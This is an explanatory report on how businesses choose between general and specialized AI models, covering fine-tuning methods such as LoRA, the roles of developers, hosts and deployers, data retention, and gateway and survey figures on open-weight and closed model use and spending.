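# General and specialized AI models in business: what firms deploy and what it means for safety

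## What makes a deployed model general or specialized?

An AI model is a program whose behavior comes from weights, which are numbers set during training on examples, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Most firms now have language models in mind, which take in and produce text. Suppliers bill for their use by the token, a chunk of text often shorter than a word. A firm can use a general model, such as Claude, GPT, DeepSeek or Kimi, which is trained to handle many kinds of task, and leave its weights unchanged. Or it can use a specialized model, which somebody trained or retrained for one task or field. The choice affects cost and quality. It also affects safety, because it influences who holds the weights, who can read what passes through the model, and who can fix the model when it misbehaves.

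Banks and insurers ran specialized predictive models, such as fraud scores, long before language models existed. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) recounts that in those days a single organization, often a single researcher, would do everything from collecting the data to evaluating the finished model. General models let firms build on somebody else's work instead, but firms that do so depend on a supplier.

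A bank that wants an assistant to answer its customers' questions can now choose either a general or a specialized model. This example helps clarify most of the field's vocabulary.

### Breadth, size, openness and change

Business writing often groups together four separate properties of a model: how broad its abilities are, how large it is, whether its weights are open, and whether anyone has changed them since release.

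"General" and "specialized" refer to the breadth of tasks a model can perform. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks, rather than serving one function or domain. It also distinguishes models from systems. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and web access. A narrow system can also use a general model. For example, a bank's assistant that discusses only mortgages and lost cards may well run on one.

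A model's size is its number of weights, or parameters. A small model has few compared with the largest models of its time, and it may be general or specialized. Gradient Labs, a startup that automates customer support for banks, uses GPT-4.1 together with the mini and nano versions of GPT-5.4, according to OpenAI's *Gradient Labs gives every bank customer an AI account manager* (2026). The mini and nano versions are the small models in a general family. Some years ago, Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a model specialized for finance. It had 50 billion parameters, which was large for a specialized model.

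Openness concerns who may have a model's weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts a model as open-weight if its developer provides the complete weights, the tokenizer (the part that cuts text into tokens), a description of the architecture and enough code to run the model. Anyone may then download, run and alter it. A closed model's weights stay with its developer or the developer's cloud partners, and customers use the model over a network. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reserves the stronger term "open source" for models released with their whole production workflow, including training data. OpenAI, best known for closed models, has also released the open-weight GPT-OSS in two sizes, with 117 billion and 21 billion parameters.

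Deployed models also differ in whether they have been changed since release. The developer of a general model normally trains it to refuse harmful requests and behave as intended, and later retraining can weaken that safety training. Firms can retrain an open-weight model, but many can run one unchanged. Closed models can also be retrained, which *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes as joint work in which the developer supplies the model and the computers and the customer supplies data and expertise. But OpenAI is ending self-serve retraining. According to *Deprecations*, its running list of services being withdrawn, it closed the service to new customers on May 7, 2026 and will accept no new jobs from existing customers after January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already retrained will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models.

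Industry analysts routinely blur these distinctions. Gartner (2025) contrasted "small, task-specific" models with "general-purpose large" ones in a forecast, treating small and narrow as one property, and counted a model that merely retrieves information from company documents as specialized. Forrester contrasts massive general models in the cloud with fine-tuned models that are smaller and mostly open-weight. That may describe typical models fairly, but it can't be used to count specialized ones. Most market data compare open-weight with closed models, and a rise in the open-weight share could come entirely from firms that run general models unaltered.

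The line between general and specialized models is also blurry, because a model trained for one task may still be able to do others. A general model retrained on bank questions, for example, can probably still write a passable poem. Changing a model's weights also doesn't always specialize it. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that firms also modify models to improve their overall performance.

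### From a prompt to a new model

Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant what it costs to pay off a mortgage early. A general model can explain what a prepayment penalty is but can't give this bank's terms. There are several ways to add that information, and the simplest don't change the model's weights.

The bank can add instructions to the prompt, the text sent to the model with the customer's question, telling it to answer politely, discuss only the bank's products, and pass complaints to a person. It can add retrieval (usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG), in which software searches the bank's documents for relevant passages and pastes them into the prompt, so that the model answers from the current mortgage policy and can cite it. It can also connect tools, such as a program that looks up an account balance when the model calls it. Williams and colleagues use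 the term "scaffolding" for software that surrounds a model and structures its work. Developers sometimes train a model to use tools, but connecting the balance lookup to a model that can already call tools doesn't change its weights, so the bank still has a general model after all three steps.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of examples or tasks. The model it starts from is called the base model. Some writers use that term only for models fresh from their first round of training, but here it covers any starting point. The examples may be questions paired with good answers, or the training may reward good outputs and penalize bad ones. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a great deal of computing for a very large model and requires storing a full-sized copy for each task.

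Low-rank methods are the cheap alternative, and *LoRA* (2021) introduced the best known of them. Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying lists of numbers by large matrices of weights. LoRA freezes each original matrix θ₀ and trains two thin matrices beside it, so that an input x gives the output

y = θ₀x + BAx

where A has only r rows and B only r columns, and r is small. If θ₀ measures 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With r = 64, A and B together hold 524,288, or about 3% of that. B usually starts at zero, so at the outset the model behaves exactly as before. On GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, the method cut the number of weights to train by a factor of up to 10,000.

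Fine-tuning with LoRA changes a model's weights for practical purposes, even though the original weights stay frozen during training. *BaLoRA* (2026), a later variant, describes the usual last step, which is to add the product of the added matrices, BA, to the original matrix, leaving a single altered matrix. A firm can also keep the added matrices in a separate file, called an adapter, and load it when needed. Either way, the model computes with different numbers from those its developer released and tested.

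Distillation trains one model, usually smaller, on the outputs of another. It changes the weights of the "student" but not the "teacher". Because it needs only the teacher's outputs, it can copy abilities from a closed model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading ones. In practice, distillation can be hard to distinguish from ordinary fine-tuning, because so much training data now comes from other models.

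Training from scratch is the heaviest option, in the sense that the firm has to make the whole model and set every weight itself. This costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading general system, but it can cost very little for a model that only sorts messages into categories.

In *FinRAG‑12B*, Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues (2026) combined these methods. They took Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight general model from Google, and fine-tuned it with LoRA to answer bank customers' questions from retrieved documents. They used 98,648 training examples, many of them written by language models. More than a fifth of the training mixture taught the model to answer "I don't know" when the documents did not contain the answer. Training took 360 hours of processor time and cost $1,800, excluding the labor of preparing the data. They then rounded the weights to four bits each, which shrank the model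 from 24 to 8.4 gigabytes and let it run on a single graphics card. Rounding doesn't teach a model anything, so a general model is still general afterward.

### Who does what

Each of these steps needs somebody to carry it out, and often it is not the bank. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, drew a network of about 9,700 organizations from public documents, in which an "upstream" organization supplies something that a "downstream" one needs. Five roles in that chain matter most for a deployed model:

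- The **developer** trained the base model.
- A **modifier** changes a base model's weights.
- The **host** owns or runs the computers on which the model operates.
- The **deployer** puts the model to use in its own work or product.
- The **user** is whoever types the question, here the bank's customer.

Williams and colleagues use "downstream developer" for anyone who alters another organization's model, including those who only build scaffolding around it. "Modifier" is narrower because retraining can undo things that a prompt leaves in place.

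One firm may fill several roles. Cen and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which does research, supplies models and runs its own chatbot. For FinRAG-12B, the roles are split among firms: Google is the developer, the banking-software company Backbase is the modifier, and the deployers are more than 40 financial institutions, which did not have to train anything. At Ryt Bank in Malaysia, nearly all the roles are on the bank's side. *Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the bank's assistant, which can carry out transfers once the customer approves them. The assistant runs on a specialized version, with under 10 billion parameters, of ILMU, a closed model that the bank's own side developed. The bank hosts this version and loads a different LoRA adapter for each of four jobs: screening out harmful requests, working out what the customer wants, handling payments and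 answering common questions. Ryt's model is small, specialized, modified and closed, so it doesn't fit the analysts' picture of small open specialists and large closed generalists.

### Five builds of the bank's assistant

The bank could build its assistant in at least five ways. In the table, "traffic" means customers' questions and the model's replies, which the bank itself can see in every case.

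| Build | What the bank runs | Who holds the weights | Who else can see the traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | A closed general model with instructions in the prompt | The developer or its cloud partner | Whichever of the two hosts the model |
| (b) | An unmodified open-weight general model on a cloud host | The host has a working copy; anyone may download one | The host |
| (c) | A fine-tuned open-weight model on the bank's own machines | The bank, and any outside modifier | Nobody, unless the bank lets them |
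| (d) | A small classifier, trained only to sort requests, on the bank's own machines | The bank | Nobody, unless the bank lets them |
| (e) | A router over several of these | Whoever holds each model | The router's operator, and the host of each model that a request reaches |

A host sees the traffic in the sense that its computers have to process every question to answer it. The contract determines whether the host also stores the text and whether a person may read it later.

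For build (a), the contract terms vary. OpenAI by default logs prompts and responses for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and lets approved customers opt out, with exceptions. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum of 30 days for its most capable models, with automated review, because some misuse shows only across many requests. Some eligible customers can have zero retention for a limited time. Anthropic also worked out an option with the security chiefs of large US banks, among others, that stores the data in the customer's own cloud account while Anthropic's automated systems scan it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that the resulting flags go to the customer's staff. If the bank uses the same models through Amazon's cloud, Amazon keeps the text for up to 30 days and may review it, and Anthropic does not receive it, according to AWS's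 *Data retention*. So even the developer of a closed model cannot always review the text. A bank that buys its assistant from a vendor such as Gradient Labs adds another firm between itself and the developer.

In build (b), the developer has published the weights and normally has no further role. But if the bank rents the open-weight model from the developer's own service, the developer is the host and sees what any other host would see. On Amazon's service, storage depends on the model, and AWS stores nothing for models that permit zero retention. The bank can also move the same weights to another host, which no customer can do in build (a).

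FinRAG-12B would be an example of build (c) if a bank ran it in its own building. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) notes that an organization can be its own host in this way, using a self-contained machine on its premises. Outside parties then can't see the questions, so they can't spot misuse in them.

Build (d) most resembles the old fraud score. It reads a message such as "my card hasn't arrived" and returns only a label, which other software or a member of staff acts on. Researchers test such classifiers on Banking77, a collection of over 13,000 customer queries in 77 categories. The classifier in *DeepOpen* (2026) sorted 94.1% of the test queries correctly in its best run, against 94.35% for a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, about 17.7 times as many as the classifier has. A general model can also do this job. In *RuleChef*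 (2026), Kimi K2 scored over 98% with only a prompt, but it was tested on just 200 queries from 25 of the categories, so these results don't show which kind of model is better.

Build (e) connects the others through a router, which is software that decides which model handles each request. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey of the methods, distinguishes between routers that choose a model using only the question and those that check a first answer and pass the question to another model if the answer seems poor. A classifier like build (d) can make the choice. *Spyre-Accelerated Retrieval-Augmented Generation on IBM LinuxONE* (2026) describes a banking design for IBM's large business computers in which a classifier with about 60 million parameters sorts each query in tens of microseconds. In this design, a request for an account balance should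 go straight to the bank's transaction software, without using a language model. If the classifier's confidence falls below a set threshold, 0.85 by default, the system may ask the customer to rephrase.

In build (e), the router therefore determines who can see each question. A question about opening hours might never leave the bank, while one about a complicated dispute might go to a closed model hosted elsewhere. A question passed from one model to another can reach two hosts. Some firms leave the routing to a gateway, an outside service that passes requests to many models and records the traffic. The gateway's operator can then see all of this traffic, including requests sent back to the bank's own machines.

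## Which models do firms use, and which do they pay for?

Firms rarely have to disclose which models they run, so most of the evidence comes from businesses that route their requests, process their payments or invest in their suppliers. Each publishes figures about the customers it can observe. Their most recent figures for how much firms use open-weight models range from 19% to 78%. The spending figures are more consistent, with closed models accounting for most of the spending in every dataset that covers both use and spending, because their tokens cost several times as much as those of open-weight models.

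These data don't establish how much firms rely on specialized models. The leading open-weight families, DeepSeek, GLM (from the Chinese developer Z.ai) and Kimi (from Moonshot, also Chinese), are all general models. A bank that moves its assistant from Claude to Kimi can hold the weights itself, but it still runs a general model.

### Tokens on the gateways

OpenRouter is a gateway that gives developers and companies access to models from dozens of labs. Its *State of AI 2026* (2026) draws on a year of traffic up to the end of November 2026, totaling 209 billion requests and 3.13 quadrillion tokens. Open-weight models handled 31% of tokens in the week of December 1, 2025, 73% in the week of November 9, 2026, and 78% two weeks later.

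Although closed models' share fell, their weekly traffic grew roughly fifteenfold, from about 3.7 trillion tokens to about 55 trillion, because total traffic rose from 5.4 trillion to 250 trillion. Some customers surely switched to open-weight models, but across the whole platform, use of both kinds grew.

Vercel, a company that hosts websites and web applications, publishes a monthly index from its own gateway. Its *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that open-weight models processed 11% of tokens in April and 29% in June, with just under 4% of spending. In July they had 36% of tokens and 8.6% of spending, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) puts their August share at 56% of tokens and 14% of spending.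 By October 19 their share of tokens was above 70%, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026).

These shares are probably too low, because for June and July Vercel counted only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, which serve their own open-weight models on the gateway. That leaves out Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Vercel did include those models when it counted customers instead of tokens, and found that roughly one in eight of its enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production in June, a much smaller share than the 29% of tokens.

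Databricks, which sells data and AI software to enterprises, also has a gateway, and its figures are much lower. Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise : Databricks révèle l'essor des modèles ouverts et du multi-fournisseur* (2026) reports that open-weight models' share of tokens there rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in early November, based on data from more than 10,000 organizations. The share reached about 33% in September, then settled at around 31% while OpenAI was making deep price cuts, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the cuts stopped the growth. The measure covers only models that Databricks hosts, and counts Qwen, Llama, GPT-OSS and Gemma as open-weight along with the leading Chinese models.

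All three companies have a commercial interest in customers mixing models, since a firm that wants only Claude has less need of a gateway. Databricks also hosts open-weight models for a fee and has published an argument for using them on its platform. But this shared interest can't explain why OpenRouter's open-weight share in November was more than twice that of Databricks.

### Where the money goes

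The spending figures look very different. Closed models still receive nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter, and they received 86% on Vercel's gateway in August.

The August figures are enough to work out the price gap. Dividing a group's share of spending by its share of tokens gives its average price relative to the gateway's overall average. Open-weight models come out at 14/56, or 0.25, and closed models at 86/44, or about 1.95. The ratio of the two is

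(14/56) ÷ (86/44) ≈ 0.13

so an open-weight token cost about an eighth as much as a closed one. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, did the same calculation the other way up and found that closed tokens cost about 7.8 times as much. The gap moves around, and the same arithmetic gives about a tenth for June and a sixth for July. OpenRouter's November shares imply that a closed token cost roughly eight to eleven times as much as an open-weight one.

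Much of the gap behind that one-eighth figure comes from which tier of model customers buy, not from openness itself. Vercel found that in July, DeepSeek's cheapest model, V4 Flash, cost a sixteenth of the gateway's average price per token. OpenAI's cheapest GPT-5 model, GPT-5-Nano, cost a sixth, so the open-weight model cost a bit more than a third as much as the closed one. Two open-weight newcomers, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, cost more than eleven times DeepSeek's average rate, about the same as Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's cheapest model. They accounted for nearly all of the rise in open-weight spending that month.

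Investors' estimates cover more than gateway traffic. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), the venture capital firm's yearly report on enterprise AI, puts "open-source" models at 19% of usage, up from 11% a year earlier, and at 4% of spending. It estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of what enterprises spend on APIs, the connections through which their software sends requests to models, while OpenAI receives 31% and Google 9%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so it has an interest in these findings. However, Vercel's data also put Anthropic first, with 64% of gateway spending in August.

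Ramp, which sells company cards and expense software, can see what its customers pay. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that the top models from Anthropic (Opus and Fable) and OpenAI (Sol and Astra) took 69.5% of spending in October, up from 67.7% the month before. The remaining 30.5% can include cheaper closed models as well as open-weight ones, so it does not measure the open-weight share.

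| Source | Whose use | Date (2026) | Open-weight share of use | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | Developers and companies on its gateway | Late November | 78% of tokens | Closed: nearly 75% |
| Kitson, from Vercel's data | Teams running applications through its gateway | August | 56% of tokens | Closed: 86%, at list prices |
| Le Monde Informatique, from Databricks' data | More than 10,000 organizations | Early November | 30.9% of tokens on models Databricks hosts | Not in these figures |
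| Menlo Ventures | Enterprises | To September | 19% of "usage" | Open: 4% |
| Kharazian, from Ramp's data | Businesses that use Ramp | October | Not in these figures | Top Anthropic and OpenAI models: 69.5% |

### Why the shares differ

The sources differ partly because they cover different customers. OpenRouter and Vercel serve many developers who build their own software and can change models easily. Switching models on Vercel's gateway takes a one-line code change, and of the thousands of teams that ran more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in five changed at least a quarter of their model mix. Databricks' customers are enterprises, and Menlo tries to estimate enterprise use as a whole. Guillermo Rauch, Vercel's chief executive, wrote in August that enterprise adoption of open-weight models was "still early", as Vaughan-Nichols reports.

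The token is also a poor unit for comparing work, now that agents send most of the traffic. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, calling tools as it goes. At each step the software usually sends the model the earlier instructions, files and results again. Suppose that every step adds 1,000 tokens and the agent takes 112 steps, which is the average number of turns in an agent's conversation on OpenRouter. The model then reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and so on, for a total of

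1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 112) = 6,328,000 tokens

although the task produced only 112,000 tokens of new text.

OpenRouter classifies traffic as coming from agents or people by how each customer's access key behaves, such as how often it calls tools and how quickly its requests follow one another. By this measure, agents' share of tokens rose from 19% in December 2025 to 79% in November 2026, though they made only 21% of requests. Their requests averaged 86,200 tokens in October, compared with about 3,500 for keys that behaved like people. One developer who switches a coding agent to DeepSeek can therefore change models' token shares as much as many people switching chatbots.

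Discounts for repeated input further widen the gap between token counts and spending. Hosts can cache text they have already processed and charge less when it is sent again. On OpenRouter, an uncached input token costs nearly 8 times as much as a cached one, and an output token costs 28 times as much. In November, agent use cost an average of $0.12 per million tokens, against $0.41 for keys whose usage looked human. If open-weight models handle more of this repetitive traffic, their average price will look low partly because more of their input is cached. Free models also add to token counts without adding to spending. One of them, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, was among OpenRouter's ten busiest models in early December.

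Vercel and Databricks calculate spending from developers' published list prices rather than actual payments, so their figures would overstate spending by a large firm with a negotiated discount on Claude. Ramp records payments, but a few very heavy spenders dominate its totals. Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic, and these businesses are largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. The median firm in the top 1% spends $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median firm overall spends $16.32. The 69.5% share for top models therefore mostly reflects what the heaviest spenders buy.

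A great deal of use never passes through a gateway. Employees who use ChatGPT or Claude under a company subscription are using the developer's own service, as are many firms that connect their software directly to OpenAI or Anthropic. Tunguz (2026) warns that this biases the data in *Model release exhaustion*, an investor's analysis that relies on OpenRouter's rankings. The omitted spending is large. Menlo puts the market for AI applications at $77.3 billion, including $25 billion for chatbots and $34 billion for coding tools. The labs' own coding agents account for $24 billion of the coding total.

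A rough estimate from OpenRouter's published rates suggests that it covers only a small part of the market, something like 1% of spending. It processed 182 trillion tokens in the week of November 9. If agents sent 79% of them at $0.12 per million, agents spent about $17 million. Agents accounted for 54% of spending in November, so all customers together spent about $32 million that week, or about $1.7 billion a year at that pace. Menlo estimates that enterprises spend $177 billion on deploying AI. The comparison is loose because Menlo's total includes finished applications as well as access to models.

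Gateways miss some open-weight use too, since a firm that runs a downloaded model on its own machines doesn't have to send its requests through anyone else. Even so, the gateways' figures probably overstate the open-weight share of the whole market, because firms content with a single closed supplier have little reason to use a gateway, and Menlo's broader estimate is far lower. But it's hard to be sure of the direction of the error, because Menlo has a stake in the answer and nobody has a good count of what runs on private machines.

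### Cheap general models

The better-supported conclusion is that firms send a growing share of their tokens to cheap general models, some open-weight and some closed. Several of the datasets here separate cheap "lite" tiers from premium ones, but none sorts traffic by number of parameters.

OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* lists its ten busiest models for the thirty days to December 7, 2026, which processed about 631 trillion tokens. Five have "Flash" in their names, a common label for a developer's faster and cheaper tier, and these processed about 514 trillion tokens, or 81% of the total. Including GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, raises the share to 87%. One version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accounts for more than half of the top ten's total.

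Closed models show the same pattern. In July, the average price of an OpenAI token on Vercel's gateway fell to 58% of its June level because 85% of OpenAI's added volume went to GPT-5-Nano. The average price per token across the whole gateway fell 13.6% that month, and Vercel calculates that it would have been flat if customers had kept June's mix of models. In the first half of September, according to Kitson, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol processed 27% of OpenAI's tokens on the gateway and accounted for 71% of the spending on OpenAI models. The cheaper Luna and Nano processed more than twice as many tokens as Astra and Sol, but customers spent a ninth as much on them. On average, a token from the premium models therefore cost at least 18 times as much as one from the cheaper models, a wider gap than the average between closed and open-weight models.

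Models in a cheap tier can be large. Nemotron 3 Ultra is free to OpenRouter's users and is listed as having 550 billion parameters. Qwen4 35B A3B, which is small by current standards at 35 billion parameters, processed about 0.5 trillion tokens in its first week on the rankings, compared with 77.8 trillion for the leading DeepSeek model that week. But small open-weight models are the easiest to run on a firm's own machines, so their share of gateway traffic may understate how much firms use them.

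Specialized models are even harder to find in these data. Many may run on firms' own machines, where no gateway records their use. Vercel's open-weight token share for June and July counted only the four developers' own services, so it would have excluded a model made from Gemma, such as FinRAG-12B, even if firms had used that model through Vercel's gateway.

A small classifier also barely shows up in a chart of token shares, even if a firm uses it constantly. Suppose a bank uses one to sort every customer message it receives, a million a month at 30 tokens each. That comes to 30 million tokens a month, about as many as 350 average agent requests on OpenRouter.

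The clearest specialized model in the gateway data is TypeSafe AI's Jev. It makes structured decisions inside software and returns answers in a fixed form that a program can use directly, whereas a general language model would write free text. Vercel's *Jev is the fastest-adopted model in AI Gateway history* reports that in its first 24 hours Jev reached more than twice the share of teams that any other recent launch did. Almost 13% of paying teams used it that day, according to Kitson. This shows that developers were curious about a specialized model they could try without training anything. But the measure counts a team that sent a few test requests the same as one that put Jev into production, and first-day data doesn't show how many teams kept using it.

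### Large firms

Surveys of executives can cover use that doesn't pass through a gateway. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of 100 executives by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The executives worked at companies in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies, with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Of these companies, 78% used OpenAI models in production and 44% used Anthropic's. Over a third preferred closed models, a share that had risen steadily since March 2024. The executives cited the pace of improvement, a shortage of in-house AI talent and data security.

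That is weaker evidence against open-weight models than it may seem. Over a third can be well short of a majority, and an executive who prefers closed models may still use open-weight ones for some jobs. The sample wasn't random, and a16z invests in OpenAI, as the authors disclose. The post also dates from January 2026, before most of the open-weight growth on the gateways. Still, the result fits with Databricks' 7.3% in July and Vercel's one in eight enterprise customers in June. Large firms seem to have started using open-weight models later than developers did, and Databricks' rise to 31% by November suggests that many have since moved some of their work to them.

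Few large firms rely on a single model, so they often have to choose which model to use for each job. In the a16z survey, 81% were testing or using three or more model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. Wang and colleagues add that large enterprises had turned from fine-tuning toward prompting and routing. On Databricks' gateway, the share of companies that had used only one provider fell from 64% in July to 28% by November 2. That share was likely to fall, because the measure counts every provider a company has tried since July 20, even once. Vercel's first *AI Gateway production index* found that high-volume workloads used more than 30 distinct models on average.

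### Coding, back offices and customer service

Firms spend most of their AI money on coding. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Coding is also the largest use on Vercel's gateway by tokens. In July, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the coding tokens there, while Anthropic received more than 80% of the money spent on coding. Developers may be giving routine steps to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one, but the totals could equally come from different teams with different budgets.

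Back-office agents, which handle a company's internal administrative work, are a smaller category but the most expensive per token. In June they used 5% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway and accounted for 14% of the spending, so their tokens cost nearly three times the average. Anthropic received at least 72% of the spending in this category, as it did in coding agents and in app generation. Vercel suggests that customers keep expensive models for work where mistakes have serious consequences. This is plausible, but the traffic records cover only what customers bought, not their reasons.

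Customer service has grown fastest in Ramp's data, from 0.8% of classified spending in June to 13.3% in October. The a16z survey found that, among large firms, OpenAI leads in customer support and other early uses, such as general chatbots. Kharazian expects support teams to favor fast, cheap models over premium ones. If they do, lite general models and small specialized ones would compete most directly for products like the bank's assistant.

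Some of the open-weight growth came from consumer products rather than firms' internal work. In June, consumer products accounted for 43% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway and 26% of the spending. Google's models processed 57% of the tokens in personal assistants at the time. A month later, Google's share of that category had fallen by more than half and DeepSeek's had more than tripled. DeepSeek's rise to second place by volume, which did much to lift the open-weight share, thus came largely from companies switching models in consumer products.

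## How many firms train or fine-tune their own models?

According to Menlo Ventures' 2026 survey, roughly one in ten firms that build software with AI also retrain the models they use, nearly all with outside help. Other surveys give much higher numbers, mostly because their questions and respondents differ. More firms probably run a specialized model than train one, since many firms can use the same model, as with Backbase's FinRAG-12B.

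### What the surveys count

*美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news report by 观察者网 on Menlo's findings, reports that 10% of AI developers post-trained models in 2026, up from 6% in 2025, and that 91% of those relied on outside partners. Post-training is any training after a model's first long round on a huge body of text, so for a firm that starts from a released model, it means fine-tuning. "AI developers" presumably means anyone who builds software on top of models, not just labs such as OpenAI. If so, companies whose staff only chat with ChatGPT aren't counted, and the share among all companies would be lower than 10%.

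Menlo's report draws on a survey of only 400 US decision-makers, which the polling company Morning Consult conducted in September 2026. If the percentages come straight from their answers, at most about 40 of them post-train models, and only about four do so without a partner. The rise from 6% is also uncertain. Menlo Ventures surveyed about 500 people for its 2025 report, and with random samples of these sizes, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 40, or about one time in nine if only half of each sample answered the question.

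It's also unclear what "relying on a partner" involves. Menlo's example is Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool and trains its models with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behavior more likely. The model has to run constantly to make these attempts, and another company, Fireworks, supplies the infrastructure. Cursor is still the one modifying the model. But a bank that pays a vendor to choose the data, train the model and hand over the result would presumably also count among the 91%, even though the vendor did nearly all of the modifying.

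ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI Report* (2026) covers a group much more likely to train models. The investment firm surveyed about 300 executives at software companies that build AI products, 87% of them in North America. Even in this group, models licensed from other companies through an API were the most used type. The companies ran about 3.3 models on average, and nearly half used two or more types. Each company counts once for every type it uses, however little it uses that type, so a company that sends most of its requests to Claude and runs one small classifier of its own would count as a user of both types.

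SaaStr's *The Builder's Economy* (2026), a summary of the same survey, puts open source at 40% of the "app layer", but that figure doesn't measure how many firms train or fine-tune their own models.

The highest figure comes from *AI Workload Priorities Diversify as Enterprises Push Compute Beyond Training* (2026). The research firm Futurum surveyed AI infrastructure decision-makers at companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue. It reports that training models for a particular domain accounts for 23.3% of primary AI workloads and fine-tuning for 17.2%, for a total of 40.5%. Running finished models at scale (inference) accounts for 34.6%, and training large foundation models for the remaining 24.9%.

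Futurum describes these percentages both as the share of enterprises with each primary workload and as shares of the computing that enterprises use. The two can differ, because if one firm in ten mainly trains models and the other nine only run them, that one firm could still account for most of the computing.

On either reading, Futurum's respondents can't be typical businesses, because it's hard to believe that a quarter of all companies above $100 million in revenue mainly train foundation models. Futurum also found that the largest AI cluster at 57% of the organizations had fewer than 2,048 accelerators, the specialized chips that train and run models. As many as 43% therefore had 2,048 or more, whereas the bank in the earlier examples could run FinRAG-12B on one accelerator. An earlier Menlo survey, from mid-2025, found more emphasis on running models (inference) than Futurum did. According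 to BigDATAwire, 49% of enterprises and 74% of startups told Menlo that inference made up most of their computing.

Menlo's and Futurum's results can both be right. Suppose 1,000 firms build software with AI, and 100 of them own large clusters. Forty of those 100 mainly train or fine-tune models, and 60 of the other 900 occasionally fine-tune one. A survey of all 1,000 would find that 10% train or fine-tune models, while a survey of the cluster owners about their main workload would find 40%. Menlo's figure is therefore the better guide to ordinary firms, while Futurum's is more useful to chip sellers.

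Even a precise count of firms that fine-tune would combine very different projects. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 training examples and recommends starting with 50, while Backbase fine-tuned FinRAG-12B on 98,648. Both Backbase and a firm that spent an afternoon teaching a model its house style would answer yes in a survey.

Menlo's surveys also cover only generative AI, so they leave out the older predictive models that banks use to detect fraud, insurers use to price policies and hospitals use to flag patients at risk. A bank could have trained 200 such models and still count as a firm that doesn't train AI if it uses Claude without fine-tuning it. The 10% is a poor estimate of how many firms train specialized models of any kind.

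### Companies that have built their own

Forrester names several companies that have recently released their own models, though it calls the pace "a relative trickle across most enterprises". The best documented of these models is Thomson, from the legal and news publisher Thomson Reuters. In its launch announcement, Thomson Reuters (2026) calls Thomson a proprietary model "developed in-house" and says it started from an open-source foundation. Both descriptions are fair. Thomson Reuters could truthfully tell a survey that it uses an in-house model, post-trains, trains for a particular domain and fine-tunes, so survey results depend heavily on how the questions are worded.

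Sources differ on which model Thomson is built on. Thomson Reuters says it is Snowdon, from a laboratory the company founded with Imperial College London, and that the company has changed Thomson's starting model many times. *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance* (2026) describes Thomson as based on Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, and a smaller version, Thomson-Small-1, as based on Qwen3.6-35B. Both accounts can be right if Snowdon is itself a modified Qwen. In that case, the laboratory and Thomson Reuters would each have modified Alibaba's model before it reached law firms.

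Thomson Reuters trained the model on its own publications, including the legal database Westlaw, the tax service Checkpoint and Reuters news. It has used only about 10% of its corpus so far. The model first went through mid-training, which continues the original kind of training on a chosen body of text, and then post-training. According to Thomson Reuters, hundreds of subject experts evaluated the outputs and identified how the model failed. The company also used reinforcement learning to make the model better at condensing what it has already read and reusing documents it has fetched, so that it doesn't exceed the amount of text it can process at once or request the same document twice.

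Thomson's main published use is reviewing legal documents in bulk. Thomson Reuters says that one feature can answer up to 100 questions about each of up to 10,000 documents. According to SiliconANGLE, the company's tests measured whether answers were complete and whether the cited sources supported them. These tests suit legal work, but they can't establish the company's claim that Thomson does general-purpose work as well as frontier models. SiliconANGLE reported that a technical report with more results would follow, and Thomson Reuters has started giving specialists in law and academic researchers access so that they can test Thomson themselves.

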